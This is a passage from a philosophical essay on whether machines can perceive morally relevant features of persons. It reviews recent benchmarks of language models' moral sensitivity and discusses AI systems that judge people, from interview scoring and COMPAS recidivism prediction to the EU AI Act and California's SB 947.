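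Children also learn from a finite number of examples. Graff thinks they manage because they share a biology and an upbringing with their teachers, who can say *how* an act was wrong and not just that it was. He thinks people look for signs of this shared understanding when they judge someone's moral competence. Following the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, he says that whether an excuse for breaking a promise is acceptable depends partly on the person's tone of voice and on whether they tried to call off the promise beforehand. Because a network gives no such signs, people can judge it only by its past results, and they may not be able to predict from these what it will do in a new case.

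Graff acknowledges that more examples have helped networks recognise images and write fluent text. He expects morality to be harder because the relevant facts come through several senses and include memories that people share. That is a reason to expect mistakes, but a network's past results can still help us decide whether to trust it. Employers similarly rely on past behaviour when they trust people they do not fully understand.

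### Hidden rules

Some trained networks probably have something like rules that nobody can read. Singh mentions Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements. An early version said that its user should commit genocide if it made everybody happy. Nobody had given Delphi a rule that whatever makes everybody happy is right, but it answered as if someone had. Singh objects that nobody can determine why Delphi gave this answer, because no explicit theory lies behind its answers. By contrast, anyone who dislikes a verdict from her program can read the proof and dispute a premise.

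But a network that judged well would also be a problem for McDowell. Suppose a network working only from a camera and a microphone judged every case as wisely as the kindest person alive. Its verdicts would come from a long series of calculations, which a clerk with no moral sensitivity could in principle do on paper. The clerk could then reach the right verdicts by following instructions, so kindness would be codifiable after all.

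Dancy could accept this more easily. Billions of numbers are not a moral principle, since they explain nothing and nobody could appeal to them in an argument. He could say that the network had learned to judge from one case after another, as people do, and that its success supports his view. A generalist could answer that the network succeeded because it had found a pattern, which someone might one day state. To settle this, someone would have to examine the inside of the network as well as its verdicts, and might find a short rule, many resemblances between cases, or nothing that anybody could interpret.

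Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, have largely replaced programs like Singh's as the machines people ask about moral questions. When they work from text alone, they depend on descriptions, as Singh's program does, though they accept much richer ones. A model can take into account that Colin read his messages while apologising only if the client noticed this and wrote it down. If she writes only that he apologised, the model's reply might include a question about how he did it.

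It is natural to combine learning with rules, and Singh suggests that a future system could use machine learning to find the maxim before her program tests it. The proof would still be readable, but it would begin only after the network had filtered out details of the case, which is the step that made the two apologies the same.

Graff thinks every such combination fails. If the rules can override what the machine has learned, it will be too rigid, and if what it has learned can override the rules, nobody can be sure it will generalise properly. This argument is persuasive about rules that anybody could apply mechanically, but people also use rules such as "Be kind", which take skill to apply and still give others something to appeal to when they think someone has applied them badly. A machine that had learned to recognise kindness could use such rules too. The client could then tell it that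 Colin's apology was unkind and ask it to look again, though she would be relying on the machine to understand what she meant.

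## What tests of language models show about moral perception

A model can learn from the client's correction only if it has moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out what matters morally in a case. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests of language models have mostly measured whether a model's verdicts match human ones on carefully prepared cases, rather than whether the model has this ability. Such cases leave out most of the morally irrelevant details, so a model can reach the right verdict without having to pick out the relevant ones.

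### Cases with the clutter left in

Ethan volunteers at a cat rescue and is visiting a home to see whether it would suit a cat. It is a warm day after rain, and a train goes by. Boxes and bags cover the floor. Three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He tells the shelter that the home is unsuitable and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to mention it to anyone else. What should he do now?

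Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, used cases like this to test whether models can tell relevant details from irrelevant ones. Here the relevant detail is presumably whether anybody is looking after the children. The researchers asked six models and a group of lay people which features of each case matter, how much and why, what the person should do, and what other information would help.

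They began with twelve published cases, and in most of them the stakes are explicit. In one, a doctor has enough medicine for either a young child or an elderly person, and the question includes the child's longer life ahead and the family who may depend on the older patient. Then they used twelve new cases, including Ethan's.

Paid assessors, 590 for the published cases and 586 for the new ones, compared answers two at a time and chose the better one on each count. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these choices into a score β for each system, with the lay people's answers at 0. If a model scores β, the odds that an assessor prefers its answer to the lay one are e^β to 1. These were the scores for identifying what matters:

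| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | No clear difference |
| o1 | 0.24 | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | −0.21 |

GPT-4o's score of 0.33 means that assessors would prefer its answer to the lay one about 58% of the time, and Claude's score of −0.35 means they would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. The gaps are modest, but four models beat the lay people on the published cases and none did on the new ones. On the new cases, the models gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as the lay people did, so they seem to be weaker at finding and weighing what matters.

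Kilov and colleagues conclude that prepared cases make models look better than they are. This is plausible, but their new cases were unfamiliar as well as cluttered. The models' training data probably included some of the published cases, such as the story of Heinz, who cannot afford the drug that would save his wife. The models may have done worse on the new cases because they could no longer rely on memory, whatever the effect of added details such as the weather and the train. GPT-4o also helped to rewrite the new cases, and it was one of the models that did not fall behind. Developers have since replaced all six models tested.

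Professional moral philosophers also answered the new cases, and the assessors did not rate their answers above those of lay people on any measure. This fits Blum's view that good principles do not guarantee good perception. But the assessors were recruited from the general public and may have preferred answers like those they would have written.

### Adding noise to the same case

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner experiment, in which the case stayed the same and only the noise changed. The researchers tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on their set of 1,000 cases, called MORPH-1K. The cases cover concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, in settings that range from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. Each model listed the morally relevant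 features of a case as written, and again with added noise, which was a short emotional story before the case, irrelevant details inside it, or an unrelated conversation beforehand.

The researchers then measured how similar the two lists were:

1. The model answers three times about each version of the case, and the researchers merge its answers into one list per version.
2. An embedding model, a program that represents the meaning of a phrase as a long list of numbers, turns each feature into a vector.
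3. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar two features are. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and it falls as they diverge.
4. Each feature in one list gets the score of its closest match in the other list. The average of these scores is the similarity of the lists.

If one list for Ethan's case includes "the children may be neglected" and the other includes "signs that nobody is feeding them properly", the two phrases should get a fairly high score even though they share almost no words.

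Lists for unrelated cases also resemble each other to some extent, so similarity scores need a baseline. Kilov and colleagues used the average similarity across 500 pairs of unrelated cases, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 depending on the model. The clean and noisy lists for the same case averaged 0.80 to 0.86. A much smaller model scored near or below the baseline with some kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failure. The noise often changed the number of features listed, but Kilov and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing up the same content differently.

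They point out that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but does not establish it, because a model that gave the same generic answer to everything would be perfectly stable. The floors partly guard against this, since such a model's answers to unrelated cases would be just as similar, but they don't detect a constant blind spot. Theresa could read about Julio with and without a paragraph about the weather, and both times list the company's duty, the cost of changing the rota, and fairness to the rest of the department, but leave out how much pain he is in.

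An average can also hide an omission that the noise did cause. Suppose a clean list has ten features and the noisy list repeats nine of them exactly, but its closest match for the tenth scores only 0.6. The average is still 0.96, even though the missing feature might be an important one, such as the children.

Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier research, some of it on older models and different cases, for the claim that models identify the right features in clean cases. Their own results are good evidence that these models are hard to distract from whatever features they identify, but much weaker evidence that those features are the right ones.

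### From noticing to judging

A distraction might change how a model weighs the features of a case even if the model still lists the same ones. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) drew on situationism and put a short story about something pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a picnic or a foul smell, before a choice such as whether to help a hit-and-run victim. Unpleasant stories generally made models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probability of choosing that action fell by over 30% on average, even though the cases had an obvious right answer.

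That was the worst result, and it came from a small model that did worse after *any* story, even a pleasant one. The effects on GPT-4.1, the only larger model of the four, were often not statistically significant. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason first helped somewhat, but in one case Qwen3 4B reasoned that living with a dirty roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which could affect the user's decision. That is a poor reason for choosing the worse action, even if it may be a fair prediction about a person.

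Some changes to a case should change the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang's leader to save hostages. They then varied the dilemmas, for example by spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning the hostages into "your family". Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Most models shifted furthest when the text spelled out the benefits, whereas in a survey of 132 people the largest shift came when the victims were close to the person deciding. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as they did.

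The people were not obviously right. Someone may owe more to her family than to strangers, or she may just be partial to her family. If the original dilemma already made the benefits clear, spelling them out adds no new fact, so a judge who had fully understood the case would have no reason to change the verdict. These results show which features affect a model's verdict, but deciding which ones should affect it requires a further moral argument.

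How a person tells the story also affects the models' verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about the same rate as when the models judged an unchanged post again. Retelling the quarrel from a different point of view changed 24.3%. The retelling also removed the forum's vocabulary, so point of view may not fully explain the effect.

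One of their results comes close to the judgement of manner. When they added the sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models became slightly more likely to blame the narrator. In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. No model blamed him when he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, as he had originally, but three of the four did when the confident sentence replaced the question. People might react in the same way to someone who sounds so sure of himself, and perhaps they would be right to think less of him, but what he did to his girlfriend was the same in both versions.

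Changing the instructions made an even bigger difference. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the post, without asking for a verdict, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many answers offered support and practical advice instead. Another model sorted these answers into verdicts, and people who checked a sample agreed only moderately on how to classify them, so the exact figures are uncertain.

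This may help explain why models seem harsh in some studies and lenient in others. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked four models whether the narrator or the other people were more to blame in 131 quarrels. Three of the four blamed the narrator more than human raters had. The researchers chose quarrels on which people disagreed, with an average human rating of 3 on a scale from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others). GPT-4o averaged 2.86, a slight tilt toward blaming the narrator. An even split among raters doesn't mean that both sides were equally to blame, so the models weren't necessarily mistaken.

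### Why the results differ

Kilov's results from 2025 and 2026 are compatible. In 2025 the assessors compared models with people, while MORPH-1K compares each model with itself. A model could identify fewer things than a person does in Ethan's case and still identify the same ones after the train and the weather are removed. The newer models may also be better, and repeating the 2025 comparison with them would help settle whether they are.

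The emotional stories in MORPH-1K come from Shaw and colleagues, so the stories cannot explain why the two studies' results differ. Model size may explain it, since three of the four models that Shaw and colleagues tested were small, and the very small model in the MORPH-1K study also did badly. The two studies also asked the models to do different things. After reading about a foul smell, a model might still list the hit-and-run victim's injuries but be less likely to choose to help.

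MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a page from the research group at the Australian National University where Kilov works, notes that researchers who define moral competence differently reach different conclusions about what models can do. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others, published in *Nature* in 2026, offers a definition that would help. It defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

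Suppose a model tells Colin's client that she deserved better. Its answer may depend on the phone, or it may give the same answer to everyone who complains about an apology. Haas and colleagues think telling these cases apart will take a range of tests, some designed to make models fail and some to confirm that they succeed for the right reasons. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, gives allocating organ transplants as a task for which people would need this evidence before relying on a model.

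Most of the results so far are about performance. Researchers can also look inside the models, but *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) shows that this can easily mislead them. Some internal features that seem to represent morality mainly respond to the word "morally". They are almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a moral example, and they are largely inactive when a moral example lacks the word. The smaller models also contained something that responded specifically to moral content, with or without the word, but it had only a small effect on their output.

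### What somebody else has already seen

The moral cases in all these experiments are written descriptions. Even in Ethan's case, which is deliberately untidy, a writer chose the word "threadbare" and decided to mention the hug. Someone standing in that living room would have to notice the children's clothes for herself, perhaps while their parents were telling her how much they loved cats. The model has to recognise which sentences matter, and this is part of moral sensitivity. But Joan does more on the subway, because she notices the woman with the shopping bags without a written description to guide her.

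Some of the new cases do describe manner. In one, LaDonn tells her friend Chloe that she once slept with their friend Danielle's boyfriend. She lowers her head, grips her hands together and asks Chloe to keep it a secret. These gestures reach the model only through the writer's description. The question is what Chloe should do, not whether LaDonn is ashamed of what she did or just afraid that Danielle will find out.

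Shaw and colleagues also showed pictures to two of their models, but only as distractions, such as a photograph of garbage or of beautiful scenery. They left out pictures of people.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, come closest to testing how models judge a person. They asked ten models which of two people is morally better, first describing each person by one act and then by two. They used the answers to calculate Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, for 229 acts and 160 people. The sum of the ratings of a person's two acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people.

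The models also gave extra credit for extreme virtue. They tended to rate someone with one extremely good act (such as running into a burning building to save a stranger) and one minor wrong (such as punching a friend during an argument) above someone with two small good deeds (such as returning a lost wallet) when the totals were nearly equal. The advantage was 35 points, which on the usual Elo formula means winning about 55% of the time. When 25 people judged five comparisons of this kind, they were more divided than the models.

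This is closer to what Ruth's colleagues do than any dilemma is, but it leaves out the order of events. Zhang and colleagues listed each person's acts in random order, so a woman who used to blame her colleagues and now owns up to her mistakes would get the same description as one who changed in the opposite direction. They leave time-ordered profiles to future work.

In the Reddit experiments, adding the sentence "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" made models blame the narrator more. The sentence suggests a pattern but gives very little of the narrator's history. *BayesBench* (2026) does involve time, since it examines how a model's beliefs change as evidence arrives over several turns of a conversation, but it does not examine change in the person being judged. Its scale for rating the details of a case gives "This was a couple of years ago" as an example of a minor detail,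 yet if Ruth last blamed a colleague a couple of years ago, that could be the most important fact about her.

None of these studies tests whether a model can perceive someone's manner or presence, or recognise that a person has become better. None uses video of people or a long record of one person's conduct.

Someone judging an event she did not witness should at least know what information she lacks. On the new cases in the 2025 experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than lay people at saying what further information would help. But *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that four models never declined a request to judge an everyday conflict, although three of them offered a perspective more often than an explicit verdict. If the client writes only that Colin looked at his phone while apologising, a good adviser would ask whether he was expecting a call.

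### A test with matched apologies

Ruth and Colin suggest how researchers could test for more than this. They could record pairs of people who do the same act on the same maxim, and vary one other thing. A system that reliably tells the two people apart must be using something other than the act and the maxim. The pairs might look like this:

| What differs within the pair | What a perceptive judge would say |
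|---|---|
| One person reads his messages while he apologises, and the other looks at the client | Their manner differs |
| Both look at their phones, but one has explained that his daughter is in surgery | One of them has a good excuse |
| One wears a blue shirt and the other a grey one | Nothing important differs |
| One stammers and the other speaks fluently | Nothing important differs |

The researchers should begin with an open question, such as what stood out about each apology. If they asked about the phone, they would reveal the detail that the model is supposed to notice.

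A test's score should also subtract the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. Suppose a system reports an important difference in 80% of the pairs that have one, and in 30% of the pairs that differ only in something unimportant, like a shirt or a stammer. Its score would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A system that always reported a difference would score 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never did would score 0 − 0 = 0. A model therefore could not do well merely by being stable, whereas on MORPH-1K it could do so by always leaving the same thing out of its lists.

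Each pair should be available as a video, a transcript and a short summary. If a system does well with a summary that calls Colin "offhand" but badly with the video, the person who wrote the summary did the perceiving. People should also take the test in all three forms, because a machine should not be expected to find something in a transcript that no human reader can.

Deciding on the right answers would be difficult. If the researchers hire actors, they can control what differs and stipulate the maxim, as Murdoch stipulated that love or justice moved M. But actors may exaggerate, and a system could learn to recognise bad acting. With real apologies, nobody can be certain what maxim the speaker acted on. The researchers could ask the people who received the apologies, and others who know the speakers well, but these judges make mistakes too. Some speakers should be people like Anne, whose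 faces do not show what they feel. Otherwise the test would reward systems for misjudging such people, as Anne's classmates might misjudge her.

Testing whether a system perceives moral progress would require a long record, such as ten years of messages between colleagues. Researchers could write one record in which a woman gradually stops blaming other people, and another in which the same incidents happen in reverse order. A system that only added up the incidents would rate both women the same, while one that took their order into account would rate the first as having improved and the second as having got worse.

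The system would still not have shown that it understood *why* the first woman changed, whether out of concern for her colleagues or for her reputation. To test this, the researchers could hold back the last year of the record, in which she makes a mistake that nobody else is likely to discover, and ask the system to predict what she does. They would need many such records, because a system could often get one right by guessing.

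Matched pairs cannot test the perception of presence, because nobody can change what a person is like as a whole and leave everything else the same. Researchers could instead show the system an hour of a woman's ordinary conversation and five descriptions of different people, each written by a close friend of the person described, and ask which one describes her. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The descriptions would have to leave out her job, her accent and anything else that would identify her without revealing what she is like. Strangers should watch the same hour and try to pick the right description. If the strangers did no better than chance, a failure by the system would not count against it, because an hour may be too short for anyone to see what she is like.

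## Designing systems that judge people

Employers are already automating parts of management without waiting for such tests. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90% of the American managers in an OECD survey had at least one tool that does this, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Such a tool may only schedule shifts, but other systems estimate what somebody is like or what they will do next. Two well-documented examples come from job interviews and criminal courts.

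### Scoring a job interview

In an automated video interview, the applicant answers set questions alone in front of a camera. Software measures things like which words she uses, how long she pauses and how her pitch varies. Some products have also measured facial movements. A model trained on earlier interviews then converts the measurements into scores for traits like conscientiousness. These traits are supposed to last for years, but the scores are based on a few minutes of talking.

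The quality of the inference depends on what the model learned to predict. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman et al., 2022) compared models trained on people's ratings of their own personalities with models trained on interviewers' ratings of them. The evidence of validity was stronger for the models trained on interviewers' ratings. This is encouraging for an employer who wants to replace an interviewer, but it suggests that the models were best at predicting the impression an applicant makes. Strangers are poor judges of kindness, and a model that reproduced their judgments perfectly would be equally poor at judging it.

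A model can also learn from things that have nothing to do with the applicant's character. In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested interview software from Retorio, a company in Munich. An actor's personality scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf, and adding a bookshelf to the background changed an applicant's scores too. This was one product five years ago, and a newer one may well not have this problem. But an applicant who got a low score could not have guessed that the room behind her was part of the reason.

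An employer could test the scores properly by hiring people with low scores as well as high ones and comparing how well they do the job. Even if the high scorers did better, that would not show that the software had detected good character, since a salesman may sell a lot because he is ruthless.

### Predicting another offence

Judges in several American states have used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. It uses his criminal record and his answers to a long questionnaire, which has included questions about his family and friends and about whether he agrees that a hungry person has a right to steal. The last question is plainly meant to reveal what he values.

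In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS's predictions with what defendants in one Florida county did over the following two years. The program was right about 65% of the time. People recruited online, who read only a short description of each defendant, were right 67% of the time when the researchers pooled their answers. A formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions also reached 67%.

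All three did better than a blanket prediction that nobody would reoffend, which would have been right a little over half the time. But if two facts predict as well as the whole questionnaire, the questionnaire probably doesn't reveal much about character. A man of 20 is more likely to be arrested again than a man of 50 with the same record, but his age doesn't make him a worse person. The figures also cover only the offences that the police found out about, so they partly reflect where the police were looking.

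The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* acknowledge that crime prediction can help police forces that are short of resources, but warn that it can also reinforce bias and miss crucial facts about an individual that are not in the data. Colin's client might also miss a crucial fact about him, but she could ask him questions.

### What European law forbids

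Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) bans several ways of judging people. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and that the Commission's guidelines on them are not binding.

The EU AI Act bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime *solely* by profiling them or assessing their personality. The European Commission's reason is that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. This is close to the Kantian argument that courts should try acts because nobody can know another person's motives. Because of the word "solely", tools that also use other information to estimate the risk of reoffending remain legal, though the Act classes them as high-risk. The ban also exempts AI that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a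 crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts.

Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban presumably covers a system that infers from Colin's face that a client bores him, but not one that only records that he looked at his phone.

The ban on social scoring is the broadest and the easiest to misunderstand. It applies when three things are true:

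1. An AI system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time.
2. It does so from their social behaviour, or from personal or personality characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
3. The score leads to worse treatment, either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to what the person did.

In one of the European Commission's examples, a public labour agency interviews unemployed people and uses AI to score them for state support. The agency may consider age and education, but it breaks the law if the score also depends on unrelated matters such as marital status or chronic illness. By contrast, an insurer may use a device in a customer's car to detect speeding and raise her premium, provided the increase is proportionate. So the EU's AI Act mainly restricts where the evidence for a machine's judgment of a person may come from and what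 may follow from that judgment, rather than forbidding such judgments altogether.

The Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, including human oversight and standards of accuracy. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment this summer postponed them. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, they begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and law enforcement (National Law Review, 2026), and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore keep using an interview tool from 2026 for many years without meeting these duties.

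### Four ways to help choose a team leader

Suppose the printing firm wants a machine to help it choose a team leader, and Ruth and Colin both apply. A designer could build at least four kinds of system, and each would give the manager something different to work with:

| Design | What the manager might read about Colin | What Colin could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Judge acts under published rules | One misdirected order, followed by an apology: eligible | The rule, or the record of what he did |
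| Score character from behaviour | Consideration for others: 4.1 out of 10 | Very little, unless he knows where the number came from |
| Report what was noticed | He looked at his phone three times while apologising | Whether he did, and what it meant |
| Perceive, then apply rules | Offhand apology: hear his explanation before deciding | The rule, and with more difficulty the word "offhand" |

A system that judges only acts works best when people are owed the same treatment whatever they are like, as in the public decisions for which Graff would allow rule-based machines. For example, nobody should get a tax refund sooner because she has a pleasant manner. The drawback for the firm is that the system rates Ruth and Colin equally, although only one of them is likely to notice when a team member is struggling. The manager will probably want to know this, and if the system does not report it,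 she will rely on her own impressions, which nobody has written down or checked.

The case for scoring character is stronger than its record suggests. Interviewers also judge people from very little evidence, and a large employer could train a model on something more relevant than their impressions, such as how teams fared under hundreds of earlier leaders. But the firm would learn only about the people it promoted. If the model wrongly gives Colin a low score, he never leads a team, so the firm never gets the evidence that would correct the score. The mistake can last for years while the firm's figures show that the leaders it chose do well.

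A machine that only reports what it noticed could make the manager more perceptive. She might read about the phone, ask Colin about it and learn that his daughter was in surgery. But choosing what to report is part of judging. Three true sentences about the phone can damage Colin as much as a low score, particularly if the report omits that he stayed late to reprint the order. A manager with 200 reports to read may also stop asking questions and just count the unfavourable sentences.

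The remaining design uses a trained network to recognise an offhand apology and rules to limit what the firm may do as a result. Graff's objection that either the rules or the learning must override the other is weaker against rules of procedure. The rule "Nobody loses a promotion because of manner until they have had a chance to explain it" restricts how the firm may use the network's classification without correcting it. The main drawback is that a fair rule can make a bad observation look respectable. If the network is wrong to class Colin's apology as offhand, the firm can follow its procedure perfectly and still treat him unjustly, especially if his only explanation is that he always talks like that.

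The reporting design seems the best of these for a promotion, if the manager has time to ask questions and the firm gives her the rule about hearing explanations. Someone deciding thousands of benefit claims would not have that time, so published rules about acts would be safer.

### Manner and unfamiliar speakers

Any system that assesses manner has to learn what attentive or grudging behaviour usually looks like. People who behave differently from most of the examples will be at a disadvantage. Someone working in her second language may pause to find a word, and the system could classify the pause as reluctance. Anne, the autistic girl whose face did not show her regret, could be misjudged in a similar way if she applied for jobs as an adult. A model trained on fluent speakers could rate an applicant who stammers as evasive.

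A good average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Imagine that 1,000 honest people take an automated interview and 100 of them stammer. The system wrongly marks 30% of those who stammer as evasive and 5% of the others, so it misjudges 30 people who stammer and 45 who don't. Its makers could advertise that it is right about 92.5% of applicants, even though people who stammer are 10% of the applicants and 40% of those it misjudges.

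The designer could ask applicants to declare anything that affects how they speak or move, but applicants with a disability would then have to disclose it to a possible employer to get a fair hearing. The system could instead compare each person's manner with how that person usually behaves. If Colin looks at his phone more during apologies than during other conversations, that is better evidence than if he looks at it more than Ruth does. But the firm would have to record most of his conversations to make this comparison. Colleagues make such comparisons without recording anybody, which is one reason to leave judgments of manner to them.

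Human observers have the same prejudices, and an interviewer may mark down an accent without realising it. A machine is easier to test for this, because researchers can play it the same answer in two accents and compare the scores. But an applicant who meets a prejudiced interviewer at one firm may meet a fairer one at the next, while if every firm buys the same software, she will get the same score everywhere.

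### What a recording leaves of presence

A system can record all of a person's jokes and silences, but if it has to compare hundreds of people, it will usually reduce each record to something short, such as a score, and lose what made the person recognisable. Two women who both score 7.2 for warmth may have almost nothing in common. One might tease people out of a bad mood, while the other sits with them quietly until it passes. A team that needs one of them might not benefit from the other.

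A longer output would lose less. A language model could write a page about Ruth from an hour of conversation, and her friends might agree that it was like her. But the manager would still be reading about Ruth instead of meeting her, and could not tell which parts came from something Ruth did and which from what people like Ruth usually do. The European Commission makes a related distinction between known characteristics, which are mostly verifiable, and those that a system infers from other information or predicts from patterns. Nearly everything a machine could report about presence falls into the second group.

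Recording people also changes how they behave. If Ruth learns that the firm's software measures how long she waits for an answer, she can no longer just wait. She may count the seconds, or talk more to avoid seeming cold. The recording will then show how Ruth behaves while a machine assesses her, rather than the behavior the client saw.

Employers may still consider presence. A family choosing someone to look after a frail parent should care what that person is like as a whole. But the family can spend an afternoon with the candidate to find out, and a score seems to add only relief from having to decide.

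### Progress and old faults

A machine can recognise that Ruth has improved only if it has a record of what she used to be like. The European Commission reads the ban on social scoring as covering only evaluations that use data from a certain period of time, so the ban normally does not cover a single rating from one specific context. A ten-year record of Ruth's behaviour would easily meet that condition. The firm could still keep such a record lawfully if it used work data for decisions about work and treated her proportionately. But a record long enough to show her progress is more dangerous than a shorter one if someone uses it for anything else.

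Prediction from past offences is especially bad at accounting for a person's progress. Dressel and Farid's formula uses only age and number of convictions. Because the number of convictions can never fall, a man's predicted risk can fall only as he gets older, even if he has spent ten years making amends to the people he robbed.

Designers could make old faults count for less. Suppose each occasion on which someone blamed a colleague counts as 1 when it happens and loses half its weight every two years, so that after *t* years it counts as (½)^(*t*/2). Ruth did this four times eight years ago and never since, so her total is 4 × (½)⁴ = 0.25. Someone who did it four times this month has a total of 4, so this score takes account of order, unlike a simple count of incidents. But a colleague who did it once, four years ago, also has a total of (½)² = 0.25. Ruth overcame a habit and gets the same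 score as someone who had a single bad day, so her old faults count for little but she gets no credit for changing.

Deleting Ruth's old faults from the record forgives her more completely, and Kant's duty not to expose other people's faults supports it. But it also deletes the evidence that she changed. The firm might compromise by locking everything older than five years and letting only Ruth unlock it. Employees who had improved would then unlock their own records, and managers would soon suspect anyone who didn't. To prevent this, the firm would have to forbid people to use old records even in their own favour, at least for ordinary decisions.

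Most people would probably give up credit for their progress if they no longer had to answer for their past after a certain time. A prisoner applying for parole might not, because evidence that he has changed may be all he has to offer. So it makes sense to have a rule that old faults stop counting after a time in most of working life, but to keep the full record available when someone's freedom depends on whether they have changed. Even then, someone who knows the prisoner should help interpret the record, since good behaviour in prison may show only that he had no opportunity to behave badly.

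### Reasons that people can dispute

A Wisconsin court sent Eric Loomis to prison in 2013 after the judge had seen his COMPAS scores. Loomis objected that he could not find out how the program had weighed the information about him, because the company treated the weighting as a trade secret. He could check whether his answers were accurate, but he could not dispute how the program had used them. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence, and it required a written warning about their limitations.

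A rule gives people more grounds to contest a judgment than a character score does. Suppose the firm warns anyone who sends two orders to the wrong address in a year. Ruth can contest how it applied the rule by showing that one client had supplied the wrong address. She can also contest the rule itself, since it treats someone who sends 50 orders a year like someone who sends 5,000. She can raise both objections with someone who knows nothing about her character. If the firm instead gives her a score of 4.1 for consideration, she can only insist that she is more considerate than that.

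Defenders of perception have two good replies. First, people often notice something important before they can explain it, as when a nurse thinks a patient looks wrong although every reading is normal. If she had to give reasons before acting, the patient might die in the meantime. Second, a demand for reasons favours whoever is best at producing them. A fluent swindler will win appeals that Anne would lose, and a manager who rejects an applicant because of their accent can cite a rule about punctuality instead.

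The nurse's perception leads to another examination, though, and the patient loses nothing if she is wrong. When somebody will lose a job because of a perception, the person who relies on it should have to say what she noticed. Her reason need not be a rule that anyone could apply without moral sensitivity. She could tell Colin, "You were reading your messages while the client was telling you about her lost week," and he could answer that he wasn't, or that he was waiting to hear from the hospital. A particularist could give him that reason as readily as a Kantian could. So the need for reasons counts against unexplained scores, but it does not show that people must judge each other by codifiable rules.

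It is harder to say what the loser of a competition is owed. If the manager promotes Ruth over Colin because of a strong impression that people would trust Ruth, that impression may be accurate even if the manager cannot fully explain it. She can tell Colin some of what she noticed about both of them, but probably not all of it. A rule that required her to tell him everything would lead her to choose whichever candidate was easier to justify.

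A machine's explanation calls for more caution than a person's. A language model can give a plausible reason for any score, whether or not that reason affected the score. A useful explanation refers to something the person being judged can check, such as a time on a recording or an entry in a file.

California has made part of this law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire anyone. If it relies *primarily* on one, a human must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other information, such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading,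 the employer may not use that output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software reads an employee's timecards and reports that he is chronically absent. A human reviewer checks his file and finds that he is on protected leave, so the firm cannot use the report against him. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* describes a similar complaint from employees at Meta, who said that biased AI tools disproportionately selected people who had taken medical leave as candidates for layoffs.

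Corroboration works well against a mistake like this one, where the missing fact is in a file, but it protects less well against a mistaken judgement of character. If a system reports that Ruth blames other people, and the reviewer asks colleagues who still think of her as she was eight years ago, they will confirm the report.

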